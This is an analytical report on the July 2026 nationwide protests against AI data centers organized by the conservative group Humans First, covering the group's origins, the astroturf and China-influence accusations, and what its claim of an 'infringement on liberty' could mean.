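# Left and Right in the July 2026 US Data Center Protests, and Their Appeal to Liberty

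## What happened on July 18, 2026?

On Saturday, July 18, 2026, opponents of AI data centers held protests across the United States. A data center is a building full of computers that stores data or runs software, and technology companies were building very large ones to train and run artificial intelligence. The conservative group Humans First coordinated the protests and counted 142 of them in 42 states. Reuters, in *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026), called them the first nationwide effort to channel anger at the building boom, and quoted the group's complaint of an "unaccountable" buildout and an "unacceptable infringement on our liberty." The protesters included people on the left, people on the right, and some who accepted neither label.

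Humans First says it is fighting for an "America First AI policy." "America First" is a slogan of the populist, nationalist part of the American right that Donald Trump leads. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009 against bailouts, taxes and government overreach. She later helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, as Axios noted in *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*.

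### What the protesters opposed

The protests mainly targeted hyperscale data centers. The term has no exact legal threshold but means a very large facility, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the biggest can use more energy than entire cities. One project that a developer abandoned after local protests would have drawn 250 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 200,000 American homes. More than 4,000 data centers of all sizes were running in the US by spring 2026, and another 3,000 were planned or under construction, according to the *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) from ACLED, a nonprofit that records protests and political violence around the world. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest US technology companies had set aside $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centers.

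Higher electricity bills were the most widespread worry. A hyperscale center needs new power lines and substations, and sometimes new power plants. The utility typically recovers the cost through regulated rates, so households on the same grid may pay a share, depending on how regulators divide it. Fortune quoted Lorraine McAvoy, a resident near the abandoned 250-megawatt project, telling local media that the cost goes "to the people, the consumers of the utility." California Insider found residents near existing centers who reported jumps in their bills even though many developers had promised to supply their own power. But a household can't tell from its bill how much of an increase comes from the data center and how much from fuel prices or storm repairs.

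Water is an issue because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many centers remove that heat by evaporating water, which the local supply then loses. Others circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and need far less. In Imperial County, in the California desert, a proposed center could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River, or about 700,000 gallons a day. Reuters also reported the industry's reply that other industries use more. That reply has some force even in Imperial County, where farms draw far more from the same river, but it doesn't settle whether a dry region should take on another user.

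Noise is another complaint. The cooling fans run day and night, and *Stop AI Data Centers*, from the environmental group Sierra Club, describes "a permanent high-decibel drone." That is a campaign page, but residents in California Insider's account also said the sound came through their walls and disturbed their sleep. The Sierra Club adds that a finished center employs very few people for the land and tax breaks it gets.

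Some of the anger was about where the data centers went. In Frederick, Maryland, a local opponent named Bauer told the German broadcaster DW, "I'm okay with data centers in the right place." She objected to a project that had grown about 1,000 acres beyond its original plans, into farmland and green space.

### How a project gets approved

A town council or county board usually decides whether to allow a data center. A developer finds a site with enough land and a good grid connection, then buys it or takes an option on it. If the land is zoned for farms or houses, the developer asks for a zoning change, and local officials vote on it after a public hearing. Meanwhile, the developer negotiates tax incentives, which at least 38 states offer, according to ACLED.

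Early in this sequence, officials may sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal the project's details or the company behind it. Developers defend NDAs as ordinary protection against competitors and land speculators. But with an NDA in place, neighbors may not learn of the project until the hearing, after the land has been sold and officials have known about the project for months.

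The anger about NDAs is clear, but how often officials sign them is less clear. *Growing technology battles* (OK Energy Today, 2026) calls NDAs a common practice in land purchases and rezoning for data centers. It also quotes Matthew Shaw, who co-wrote a survey of opposition groups, on deals that put giant centers beside homes and "subsidize them with 90% tax cuts." *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, Reuters, 2026) says more cautiously that officials had signed NDAs "in some cases," and neither article gives a rate.

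In August 2025 CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, announced that it would operate a 108-acre site in Kenilworth, New Jersey, a borough of two square miles. The site was the former headquarters of the drug company Merck, and CoreWeave had bought most of it. In November it broke ground on a $1.8 billion complex, with a five-year, $250 million tax credit from the state. Steel utility pylons went up along residential streets. By spring, residents had realized that construction was moving ahead and that three data centers were apparently coming, and they were furious that nobody had informed or consulted them. On June 16 more than 100 of them packed a council meeting that ran for nearly five hours.

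This account comes from *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, an article in The New Republic, a magazine that openly sides with the protesters. The article doesn't mention an NDA in Kenilworth, and CoreWeave's plan had been public since August, so opponents there seem to object that nobody asked them, rather than that they couldn't have known. The mayor, Linda Karlovitch, responded that CoreWeave would pay significant property taxes and that its closed-loop cooling meant "there will be no water use," but opponents didn't believe her about the water.

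By the middle of 2026, disputes like this one had become common in politics. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI firm 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, about as much opposition as in all of 2025. That figure includes both delays and cancellations, and the causes are hard to separate. The developer of the 250-megawatt project blamed zoning changes. Voters in Festus, Missouri, unseated all four incumbent council members after the city approved a data center. Ballotpedia (2026), which tracks American elections, counted 33 efforts to recall officials over data centers in the first half of the year.

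State legislators followed with 14 statewide measures in the first quarter alone, according to a Data Center Watch count reported in The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. Some would have imposed a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building data centers. In April, Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium, and New York had adopted its own by the time of the protests. National opinion had also shifted. Brookings, the Washington research institute, cites a September 2025 poll in which the public split about evenly, but by June 2026 only a third approved of the pace of construction.

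There was also one act of violence. On April 6 someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilor, and left a note that read "No Data Centers." Gibson was home but was not hurt.

### From 13 locations to 142

Humans First announced its plan through Axios on June 18, with at least 13 locations in Georgia, California, Texas, Florida and Virginia. Kremer said the rallies would oppose the "unchecked and unwanted expansion of AI data centers." The rallies' website listed the dangers as secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise.

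The list then grew nearly elevenfold in a month. The New Republic reported a plan for 120 projects in 37 states. On the morning of July 18, Volcovici and Baertlein reported at least 125 locations. The final figure, 142 protests in 42 states, matches the one Humans First announced, and Reuters had already published it in a story dated July 18. Hardly anyone could have checked every site by then, so the number is probably a tally of events that local organizers had registered or reported. Reuters does not explain how the protests were counted.

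The total is also a count of events, not people. A dozen protesters in Tyler, Texas, add one to it, and so do several dozen in Kenilworth. Chris Barron, who handled the group's press relations, told Reuters that neither national nor city counts of protesters were immediately available. Two days later, CoStar News wrote of "thousands" of protesters in *Data center opponents say protests signal growing political significance* (2026). That may well be right, since two thousand people across 142 events would average only about 14 per event.

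Neither Reuters nor The New Republic cites an outside tally. The obvious source for one is the Crowd Counting Consortium's *US Protest Events*, a database that Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut build from news reports, social media, organizers' calendars and tips from the public. But it records a crowd size for only about 30% of events, and larger gatherings are much more likely to have one. The consortium also warns that an event missing from the database may still have happened. The July 18 protests were largely small rallies, many of them in small towns, and a day like that is about the hardest kind for such a database to capture in full.

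Outsiders can confirm only a sample of the protests. Reuters reported protesters in Fredericksburg, Atlanta and Tyler, The New Republic reported from Kenilworth, and a news photographer captured a demonstration in New Port Richey, Florida. Dodd (2026), in *El Centro joins nationwide protests against data centers*, covered one in Imperial County for a local television station. Steidler, a critic, watched a rally in Charles Town, West Virginia, and was unimpressed by its size, as he wrote in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* for the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank. These accounts show that the events were real and widely scattered, but only Humans First has vouched for the exact count of 142.

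Even if half of the 142 events had fallen through, that Saturday would still have had about as many demonstrations as the first four months of the year. ACLED recorded close to 75 demonstrations against data centers from January through April, over 40% of them in April. The comparison is rough because ACLED's methods differ from the organizer's.

Texas had the most protests, with 18, followed by Georgia with 11, California with eight, and Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana with seven each. Those six states accounted for 58 of the 142 protests, and the other 36 states with protests averaged a little over two each. The top six include Republican strongholds, a Democratic one and swing states, as one would expect of a cause not tied to one party. This is limited evidence, though, because big states have more towns to protest in, and Texas is also a hotspot for data center construction.

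Loudoun County, Virginia, has the highest concentration of data centers in the country, but Steidler, who lives a few miles from it, found no demonstration there and drove nearly an hour to the one in Charles Town. He takes the absence as a sign of weak organization. It could equally be because rallies were held wherever someone volunteered to host one. Cardona, the organizer in Tyler, was a first-time activist who told Reuters she wanted to do more than post on Facebook.

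Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's association and lobbying group, responded that companies were working with policymakers and residents so that data centers "strengthen, not strain" the communities around them, and were reducing any harm to households and businesses. The statement Reuters printed did not dispute the protesters' numbers or mention NDAs.

### Opinion, action and alliance

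Reuters called opposition to data centers one of the few issues uniting Americans across ideological lines. "Uniting" can mean several things, each of which requires different evidence.

The weakest is *shared opinion*, in which people on the left and the right hold the same view, whether or not they ever meet. Spotlight PA (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, describes two cases that required no contact between the two groups. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, rural conservatives were fighting a 40,000-acre project near the shrinking Great Salt Lake. In June, voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers.

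*Shared action* means turning up at the same event. In Kenilworth, Jennifer Wilkes, a Trump supporter, stood in the rain with Tony Faber, who runs a small anti-Trump protest on a nearby highway. Shared action can also mean one side joining the other's day of protest. A local chapter of Indivisible, a progressive network, listed a *National Day of Data Center Protests* for July 18, and the listing included Kremer's phrase "unchecked and unwanted expansion".

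In a *formal alliance*, left and right go further and join one organization or sign one agreement. Humans First and the Sierra Club would have a formal alliance if they signed a common list of demands and held each other to it. An open invitation is not enough. Humans First told Axios that anyone was welcome on July 18, but that its main purpose was to rally conservatives.

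## Who was behind Humans First, and why did its left and right wings separate?

Humans First began as a formal alliance of left and right but stopped being one about three months before the July 18 protests. The two people who incorporated it worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches and lobbies on the dangers of advanced AI. Kremer was recruited later.

The fullest account of this history is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer covers AI and politics, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given money to CAIS. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Some of the movement's donors fund work on AI risk. Transformer is therefore not a disinterested source, although it disclosed its funding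 and parts of its article are awkward for Humans First.

### From War Room to a church hall

The name came from Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who became a technology writer and then an editor for *War Room*, the podcast of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Allen mainly opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can carry people past the limits of human life. He thinks Christians in particular should object to it because it puts human invention above God's creation. By May 2025 he was summing up his view of AI as "Humans First." He never accepted the prediction, common among AI safety researchers, that AI could cause collective ruin. But he thought their warnings were compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if exaggerated.

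In 2025 Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the executive director and managing director of CAIS, and he says they began talking about a new group that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated in California what would become Humans First. NBC News, which Transformer quotes, reported that CAIS "incubated" the group and gave it an "initial loan" to repay once it had raised donations from individuals.

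The plan was for a nonpartisan group with left and right coalitions, and the right coalition needed a leader. People at CAIS asked Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs another AI safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI. He recommended Kremer, who had met Allen in December. Reuters calls Kremer a co-founder of Humans First and Steidler calls her its founder, but neither description fits well, because the group was already planned when Steinhauser recommended her.

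Kremer organized some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later chaired the Tea Party Express, which ran national bus tours. She then created several organizations to support Trump, including Women for Trump and Women for America First. Women for America First ran a bus tour against the 2020 election result that ended at the January 6 rally. Kremer helped obtain the permit for that rally but took no part in the attack on the Capitol. She was also an early promoter of the false theory that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. (Barron, the group's spokesman, objects to the phrase "conspiracy theories" for what he describes as questions about the origins of COVID and irregularities in the 2020 vote.) The Republican National Committee lists her as a committeewoman from Georgia (Talcott, 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*).

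Steinhauser told Transformer that he chose Kremer for her ability to get people to act. Kremer, who took up data centers later, told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or take their own lives.

Humans First launched publicly in March, with Kremer leading the right coalition and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, leading the left. Its town hall tour started in Florida, where it visited four cities in the first week. Kremer led a delegation to the Florida House speaker's office to demand a vote on an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had proposed.

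Later that month the tour reached St. Michael's Church on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. More than fifty people attended, including a reporter from the newsletter Spitfire News. The crowd seemed to lean liberal, and some people wore merchandise for Zohran Mamdani, the city's socialist mayor. Three organizers with backgrounds on the left spoke. They asked politicians to pledge not to take money from "Big AI," meaning 11 companies and some of their large investors. McCoy said the fight had given him "weird bedfellows," including people he agreed with on practically nothing else. Allen, who voted for Trump, sat in the back corner and did not speak.

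The Washington Examiner later described this evening as New Yorkers setting aside their political differences, with Allen representing MAGA conservatives. By Spitfire's first-hand account, the people in the room had few such differences. The organizers mentioned the Florida bill only briefly, in the question period. So even while left and right both belonged to Humans First, the group seems to have approached them largely through separate events, with a Trump ally at the front in Tallahassee and progressives in Manhattan.

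### The April split

Exactly a month after the church meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy." Kremer became its chair. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, quit over the change. McCoy worked on turning the left coalition into a separate organization, then quit too. When Transformer published its account in August, that second organization was still unfinished, and nobody had announced an executive director for either one.

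Kremer has explained the split in much the same way each time. She told the Washington Examiner that the joint group was a great idea in theory but that left and right work in completely different ways, and that "our lexicon is different." She also told Transformer that a leader with official ties to both sides would lose the trust of each, because her supporters did not want Kamala Harris as president and the other side's supporters dislike Trump. The March tour gives her explanation some support, since the organizers were already presenting the group differently to different audiences.

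Transformer offers another explanation for the split. It says attacks from Trump's allies in the technology industry seem to have "played a significant role," and names two critics the president listens to, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who was until recently Trump's adviser on AI. Trump has a record of distrusting groups that are friendly with Democrats, so a group that hoped to change his mind on AI would have had a good reason to drop its left wing.

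This is plausible, but the public attacks with known dates came too late to have caused the split. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of an AI industry super PAC, criticized Kremer in a May interview. The complaint about the group's fundraising software dates from June. An article by Jordan Schachtel, probably the most detailed attack, refers to the rebranding as a past event. Transformer also mentions undated posts on X and backroom conversations in Washington, some of which may well have come before April.

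The two explanations also overlap, since in both, conservatives distrusted a group with a left wing. They differ over whether the conservatives who mattered were potential rally-goers or people the White House might call. Internal messages from March and April could settle that disagreement, but none have become public.

If the purpose was to win over Trump's circle, it didn't work. Criticism from the right grew after April, and the group's turn toward data centers intensified it. In August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration as saying that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all." Barron replied that the group had been loyal to Trump "from the very beginning" and that the president would come to understand what his base wanted.

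The formal alliance lasted only weeks in public. By August the conservative group had hired six advisers and staff members and coordinated a national day of protest, while the left group had lost the man who was setting it up. Transformer suggests that two separate groups may not operate very differently from one group with two coalitions, but that would be true only if both groups existed.

### The letter to Trump

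The conservative version of the group made its first large public move on May 18, with a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his supporters, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI systems before release. They compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies, and warned that these AI systems could help someone design a bioweapon or break into critical infrastructure.

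This went well beyond what the administration wanted. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) noted that Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for national security reviews. That access did not give the government the power to reject a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the officials who favored testing had backed away from the idea of government approval.

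The letter is also evidence about the group's origins. Testing dangerous AI systems before release is a standard aim of AI safety organizations, but the letter used the language of the populist right, complaining about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. Critics on the right concluded that Humans First was selling somebody else's program to conservatives.

### The astroturf charge

Astroturf is a campaign made to look like spontaneous citizen action while a hidden funder or organizer directs it. Schachtel made the charge at length in *Astroturf and EA Dollars* ("EA" is effective altruism), which ran in his own publication, The Dossier. He argues that the movement's donors are Bay Area progressives who built the group to reach conservatives, who would never listen to them directly. He says their real aim is to control what AI systems may say. Schachtel also has an interest in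 the fight, as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and Transformer places him among the "accelerationists," who want as few limits on AI as possible.

Schachtel is right about the origin. Zhang and Agarwal incorporated the group while working at CAIS, and people at CAIS looked for someone to lead its conservative half. But the origin wasn't much of a secret. When Spitfire News asked about funding at the church meeting in March, an organizer said that CAIS had incubated the group and that it had since become independent. Schachtel's better complaint is that the group's website did not name its founders.

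Coefficient Giving gets its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and The Dossier puts the total above $12 million. CAIS then lent Humans First an unknown sum. Kremer said of Moskovitz to the Washington Examiner, "We have not taken any money from him." She added that he hadn't donated to CAIS for several years and that Humans First was already separate when she joined.

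Her answer can be literally true without addressing the objection, which is about indirect money. Humans First had not repaid the loan by August, though Kremer says she is raising money to do so. Until the group repays it, the loan works much like a grant. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was, and the group did not answer its question about other donors, so outsiders can't tell whether the CAIS money was a small initial sum or most of the budget. Kremer also says she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier.

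The Washington Examiner also cites a much larger figure from the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, which calculated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years on left-of-center causes, grants and lobbying. The group also said they had hired Republican lobbyists as "cover." The total is for the whole movement and isn't evidence of any payment to Humans First.

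The charge also concerns the group's software. Parker Thayer, of the conservative watchdog Capital Research Center, found in the Humans First website's privacy policy that the group used Action Network, an organizing and fundraising platform that markets itself as a tool for building progressive power. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, finds it hard to imagine a genuinely right-leaning group choosing such a platform or qualifying for it. But Humans First had a left coalition and progressive organizers when it launched. The most likely explanation is that they set up the software and nobody replaced it after April. If so, the software is further evidence of the group's origins but weak evidence of who was running it in June.

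Berrien's point about staff has the same problem with dates. Citing NBC News, he writes that one prominent organizer had spent years with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and that the head of left-leaning outreach had worked to turn out voters for Harris. The group was nonpartisan in March and adopted "America First" in April, but Berrien treats its description of itself as nonpartisan as a retreat from the "America First" position. After adopting that position, the group hired Barron, who had been a media surrogate for Trump's 2016 campaign, Ken Mayo, who had run field operations for Trump in the Florida primary, and Sarah Makin, who had been a senior adviser in the first Trump administration. Cathy Latham, the new Texas director, had signed a false certificate that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

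The accusations continued after the protests, and some were careless. Logan Dobson, of the consulting firm Targeted Victory, claimed, apparently incorrectly, that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated. On July 23, Curtis (2026) repeated the charge of left-wing control in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network*, an article for the conservative site Townhall. Other critics acknowledged that liberals had come to the rallies and faulted the group for it. Barron answered that the MAGA movement had grown by converting people into Republican voters.

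The criticisms are difficult to reconcile. Leamer objected in May that Kremer is too good at "storming buildings and rallying people to extreme causes," and he compared her to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. He was describing a real populist, which doesn't fit the idea that she is a front for Bay Area donors. Even Schachtel allows that Bannon's distrust of AI may be genuine, and he writes that the organizers "didn't build these views. They harvested them."

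Spitfire News recalled an argument by critics of CAIS that warnings about human extinction are a "smokescreen" that helps the biggest AI companies get the rules they want. CAIS disputed this. The critics' argument would imply that Humans First is serving the AI industry, whereas Schachtel's theory is that the group is trying to restrict the industry.

Humans First has a documented origin at CAIS and a documented debt to it, but there is no public evidence that CAIS directed the group after April. Jason Hausenloy, the policy lead at CAIS, said in a personal capacity that Humans First was aligned with its mission, which doesn't show that CAIS controlled the group. CAIS did not respond to Transformer's questions. By summer, the group's interests had also moved some way from those of its founders. On a version of its protest website, Humans First appealed to "patriots" from rural communities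 and called their fight "conservative values." "Existential risk," the subject CAIS is best known for, came last in a list of seven dangers.

### The founders and the local protesters

Even if Schachtel were right about everything and CAIS had planned each step, the people at the rallies would not necessarily have been acting for CAIS or anyone else. Whether the local opposition was real depends on what residents did before the national group arrived and why they came to the rallies, not on which few people in California and Washington founded the group.

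The dates are fairly strong evidence that local opposition to data centers began before Humans First joined it. The crowded council meeting in Kenilworth took place two days before Humans First announced its day of protest. Most of the demonstrations that ACLED counted in early 2026 came before the conservative group existed. By the end of March, local opponents had delayed or blocked dozens of projects, while Humans First was holding town halls about chatbots and surveillance.

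Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the Kenilworth rally, only learned from a journalist that day that Kremer had helped organize January 6. She had found the protest through a Facebook ad. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for such ads, only social media posts inviting local groups to sign up. An astroturf campaign needs someone to direct the participants, and nobody from Humans First seems to have tried to do that in Kenilworth. Organizers in other towns may have been closer to the national group.

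Humans First supplied a common date, a website and a contact for reporters. Without these, there would probably have been far fewer protests on July 18. The group therefore influenced when people protested, but their grievances could still have been entirely their own.

### The claim that China drives the opposition

A different accusation is that opposition to data centers in general has foreign backing. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience in May that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money." On *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors, the fund manager Gavin Baker suggested a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. The claim can mean that China pays American activists, that Chinese accounts post about data centers, or that those posts have changed what Americans think, and the evidence for each is very different.

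There is almost no evidence that activists were paid. The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, the television investor behind the Box Elder County project in Utah. He said his team had traced internet addresses and found two "cells" in the state working for the Chinese government: a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a Democratic consulting firm, Elevate Strategies. Both denied it. An employee told NPR reporters that O'Leary had claimed millions of dollars were flowing into the nonprofit. The reporters checked its tax filings and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. O'Leary did not respond to NPR's questions.

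In mid-May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, published a report that blamed Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with alleged Chinese backing. The report offered little direct evidence that they were working together or having much effect, and several of the groups it named denied taking Chinese money. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* describes how O'Leary used a graphic from the report in a video.

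Chinese accounts have posted about data centers, though. In June OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts about energy demand and electricity prices while posing as Americans. A private Chinese company with provincial government clients probably ran them. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said the debate "existed already" and that he saw no signs that the operation had succeeded. OpenAI depends on data centers and had an incentive to exaggerate a foreign plot, so its finding that the posts drew little response deserves some weight.

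The largest disclosure came in late August, after the protests, when the social media company X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting in ways that could manipulate the debate about AI and energy. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that rely on data centers. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported the finding under a headline that claims much more than these numbers support. The article itself called organic opposition "very real" and cited a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area.

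Independent researchers found little evidence of an influence campaign. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centers. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers but saw no need for them, because the people objecting were "real people with real passions." Social media analysts at Graphika, who had followed the subject for a year, had seen no evidence of an organized influence effort.

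Pro-AI groups and politicians pursued the accusation anyway. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups were pressing it in early June, while the industry was struggling with public worry about jobs and energy costs. The Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. His letter cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, but that figure measures how effective the opposition was, not where it came from. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. In *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China*, published in a Chinese state newspaper, Gong and Hu (2026) replied that the accusers had provided no evidence at all. That overstates the case, given the accounts that OpenAI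 had banned.

By September, *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party had "aggressively amplified" American opponents. That claim is easier to defend than a claim of funding, though the known accounts were not very effective. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant in Silicon Valley, told Axios that if the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York could agree on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop." He thought the theory mostly showed how out of touch investors were with the towns in question.

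## What did Humans First mean by an infringement on liberty?

Humans First mainly meant that companies were building data centers without giving the people nearby a real say. In American politics, "liberty" more often suggests property rights or freedom from government, and other conservatives who opposed data centers used it that way. The group's statement is closer to a demand for local democracy.

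Humans First issued a two-sentence statement, which Jander (2026) quoted in full in *Datacenter Protests Center on How Facilities Are Built*; Reuters quoted only a few words. Humans First called data centers "ground zero for Big AI imposing on our lives." It then described an "unaccountable" buildout with "no say from communities and significant local impacts," and concluded that this infringed on liberty.

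Humans First's argument depends on residents both lacking a say and facing large effects. A bakery can open without the neighbors' permission, and nobody calls that an infringement, because it affects them little. Large effects alone aren't enough either, since a town may vote for a noisy stadium and then have to live with it. The argument also needs the principle that people have a right to decide on anything that changes their surroundings so much. The group came close to stating that principle elsewhere on its site, where it wrote that "each community must be able to decide what sort of life they want."

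Claiming that residents have "no say" is an overstatement where officials vote in public, as they usually do. But a project on industrial land may not need a vote, and an NDA can leave residents little time to object. "Too little say, too late" would be more accurate. That would still be a serious complaint, because a finished data center is hard to remove even if residents replace the council at the next election.

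In an early version of its protest site, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, Humans First accused AI companies of using "backroom deals, NDAs, and shell companies" with "no informed consent from the people who live there." (A shell company has no real business of its own, so a developer can buy land through one without revealing its own name.) Informed consent comes from medicine, where a patient can refuse an operation, but a town has thousands of residents who disagree with each other. If all of them had to consent, any one could block a project. If a majority were enough, its decision would bind everyone else, including a farmer who wants to sell. The group probably meant a majority, since it wrote about communities deciding. The demand that consent be *informed* is easier to defend, because residents can't knowingly agree to a project while its size and owner are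 secret.

The group also objected to the AI systems inside the buildings. It listed mass surveillance first among AI's dangers and wrote that companies were training these systems in "facilities your community didn't agree to host." Surveillance is a more familiar threat to liberty than a rezoning. But software running in Texas can watch people in Ohio, so a town that turns away a data center does almost nothing to protect its residents' privacy. The liberty statement combines complaints about noise and surveillance, though a local vote is a reasonable remedy only for noise.

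Kremer's own explanations were mostly about representation. In her June statement to Axios she described a "disconnect between the elites and the base" and accused Washington politicians of "doing the bidding of big tech and big AI billionaires." She returned to the comparison with 2009 in a RealClearEnergy article in the week of the protests. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* quotes her as writing there that the battle then was over "bailouts and Obamacare" and is now over "runaway big tech, dangerous AI, and AI hyperscale data centers." Kremer has kept the Tea Party's complaint that people in power ignore ordinary Americans, but bailouts and Obamacare were government actions, while the main offenders she identifies now are private companies, with politicians as their helpers. The New Republic article also quotes her warning that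 the technology "could wipe us off the face of the planet," which is a claim about survival, not liberty.

### Four meanings of "liberty"

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what liberty is. Four of their definitions fit complaints about data centers, and the same project can violate liberty under one definition but not another.

The simplest conception of liberty is *non-interference*. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin called this "negative" freedom, which people have to the extent that others don't obstruct what they do. A county that forbids a farmer to sell to a data center company reduces the farmer's freedom in this sense. Neighbors don't lose freedom just because they dislike the data center, but they may if its noise drives them indoors or its pumps lower the water in their wells.

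*Secure property* means being able to keep and enjoy one's home and land. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people form governments mainly to protect their property, a word he used for their lives and liberties as well as their possessions. He held that a government may not take any part of it without the owner's consent. For taxes, however, he accepted the consent of a majority or its representatives, so a single owner could not veto a tax.

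*Self-government* is a community's freedom to make its own decisions. In an 1819 lecture, Benjamin Constant called this the liberty of the ancients, because the citizens of ancient republics met to vote on laws and on war. He contrasted it with the modern wish to be left alone in private life, and warned that a community could be free in the ancient sense while completely controlling its members. A town that votes to stop a neighbor from selling land exercises a mild form of this control.

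The last conception of liberty is *non-domination*, which Philip Pettit set out in *Republicanism* (1997). On this view, people are unfree whenever somebody can interfere in their lives without having to answer to them, even if that person never does. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill.

"No say from communities" is a complaint about self-government, and "unaccountable" is one about domination. The "significant local impacts" could be interference or damage to property, depending on what they are. So the statement touches on all four definitions, but it relies mainly on the two about power.

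Kremer leaned toward the same view when she told Transformer that Big Tech had "bought off" officials in Washington and the states, and that "now it's down to the county commission level." She was probably speaking loosely, and the article gives no evidence of bribery. But if she is right that companies control county boards, local control is a weak protection, since those boards usually exercise it. Her solution was for residents to pressure the officials, because "what they cannot buy off is the people."

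### A constructed case: the farm and the power line

Suppose a farmer sells 400 acres to a company nobody has heard of. County officials sign an NDA with the real developer, and the county then gives the project a ten-year tax break. The electric utility needs to run a new line to the site, and when a neighbor refuses to let it cross a hayfield, the utility forces the neighbor to accept it. Some version of each step is fairly common, but only some of the steps infringe on liberty, and they infringe on different kinds of liberty.

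The sale itself infringes on nobody's liberty. The farmer wanted to sell, and stopping the sale would interfere with the farmer's liberty. Hiding the buyer's identity may have cost the farmer money, because a seller who knew that one of the world's richest companies was behind the offer would have asked for more, but that is a complaint about the price, not about liberty. The neighbors have no complaint at this stage, because people sell farmland all the time without asking the neighbors, and no one has permission to build anything yet.

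The NDA is the best case for the group's statement because it damages self-government directly. Neighbors can't organize against a plan they don't know about, question their commissioners about it, or take it into account when they vote, so officials use their power without answering for it. But the NDA doesn't touch anyone's land, so it isn't interference in Berlin's sense and takes nothing that Locke would call property. How much residents lose depends on how long the secrecy lasts. If the NDA lapses six months before the hearing, they lose little, but if it lasts until the week of the hearing, the vote may be a formality. Developers can apparently manage without NDAs, since Jander reports that Microsoft has promised to stop using them with local governments.

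The argument from liberty is weaker against the tax break than protesters tend to assume. Residents may pay more or get less for their money than they would if the developer paid in full. But the developer might otherwise have gone elsewhere, in which case the county gains even from the reduced tax. Elected commissioners also approved the break, and Locke accepted that kind of consent for taxes. The obvious complaint is that the break is unfair, since a small local business doesn't get one. It becomes a complaint about liberty mainly if the NDA kept voters from knowing about the project while the commissioners negotiated the terms.

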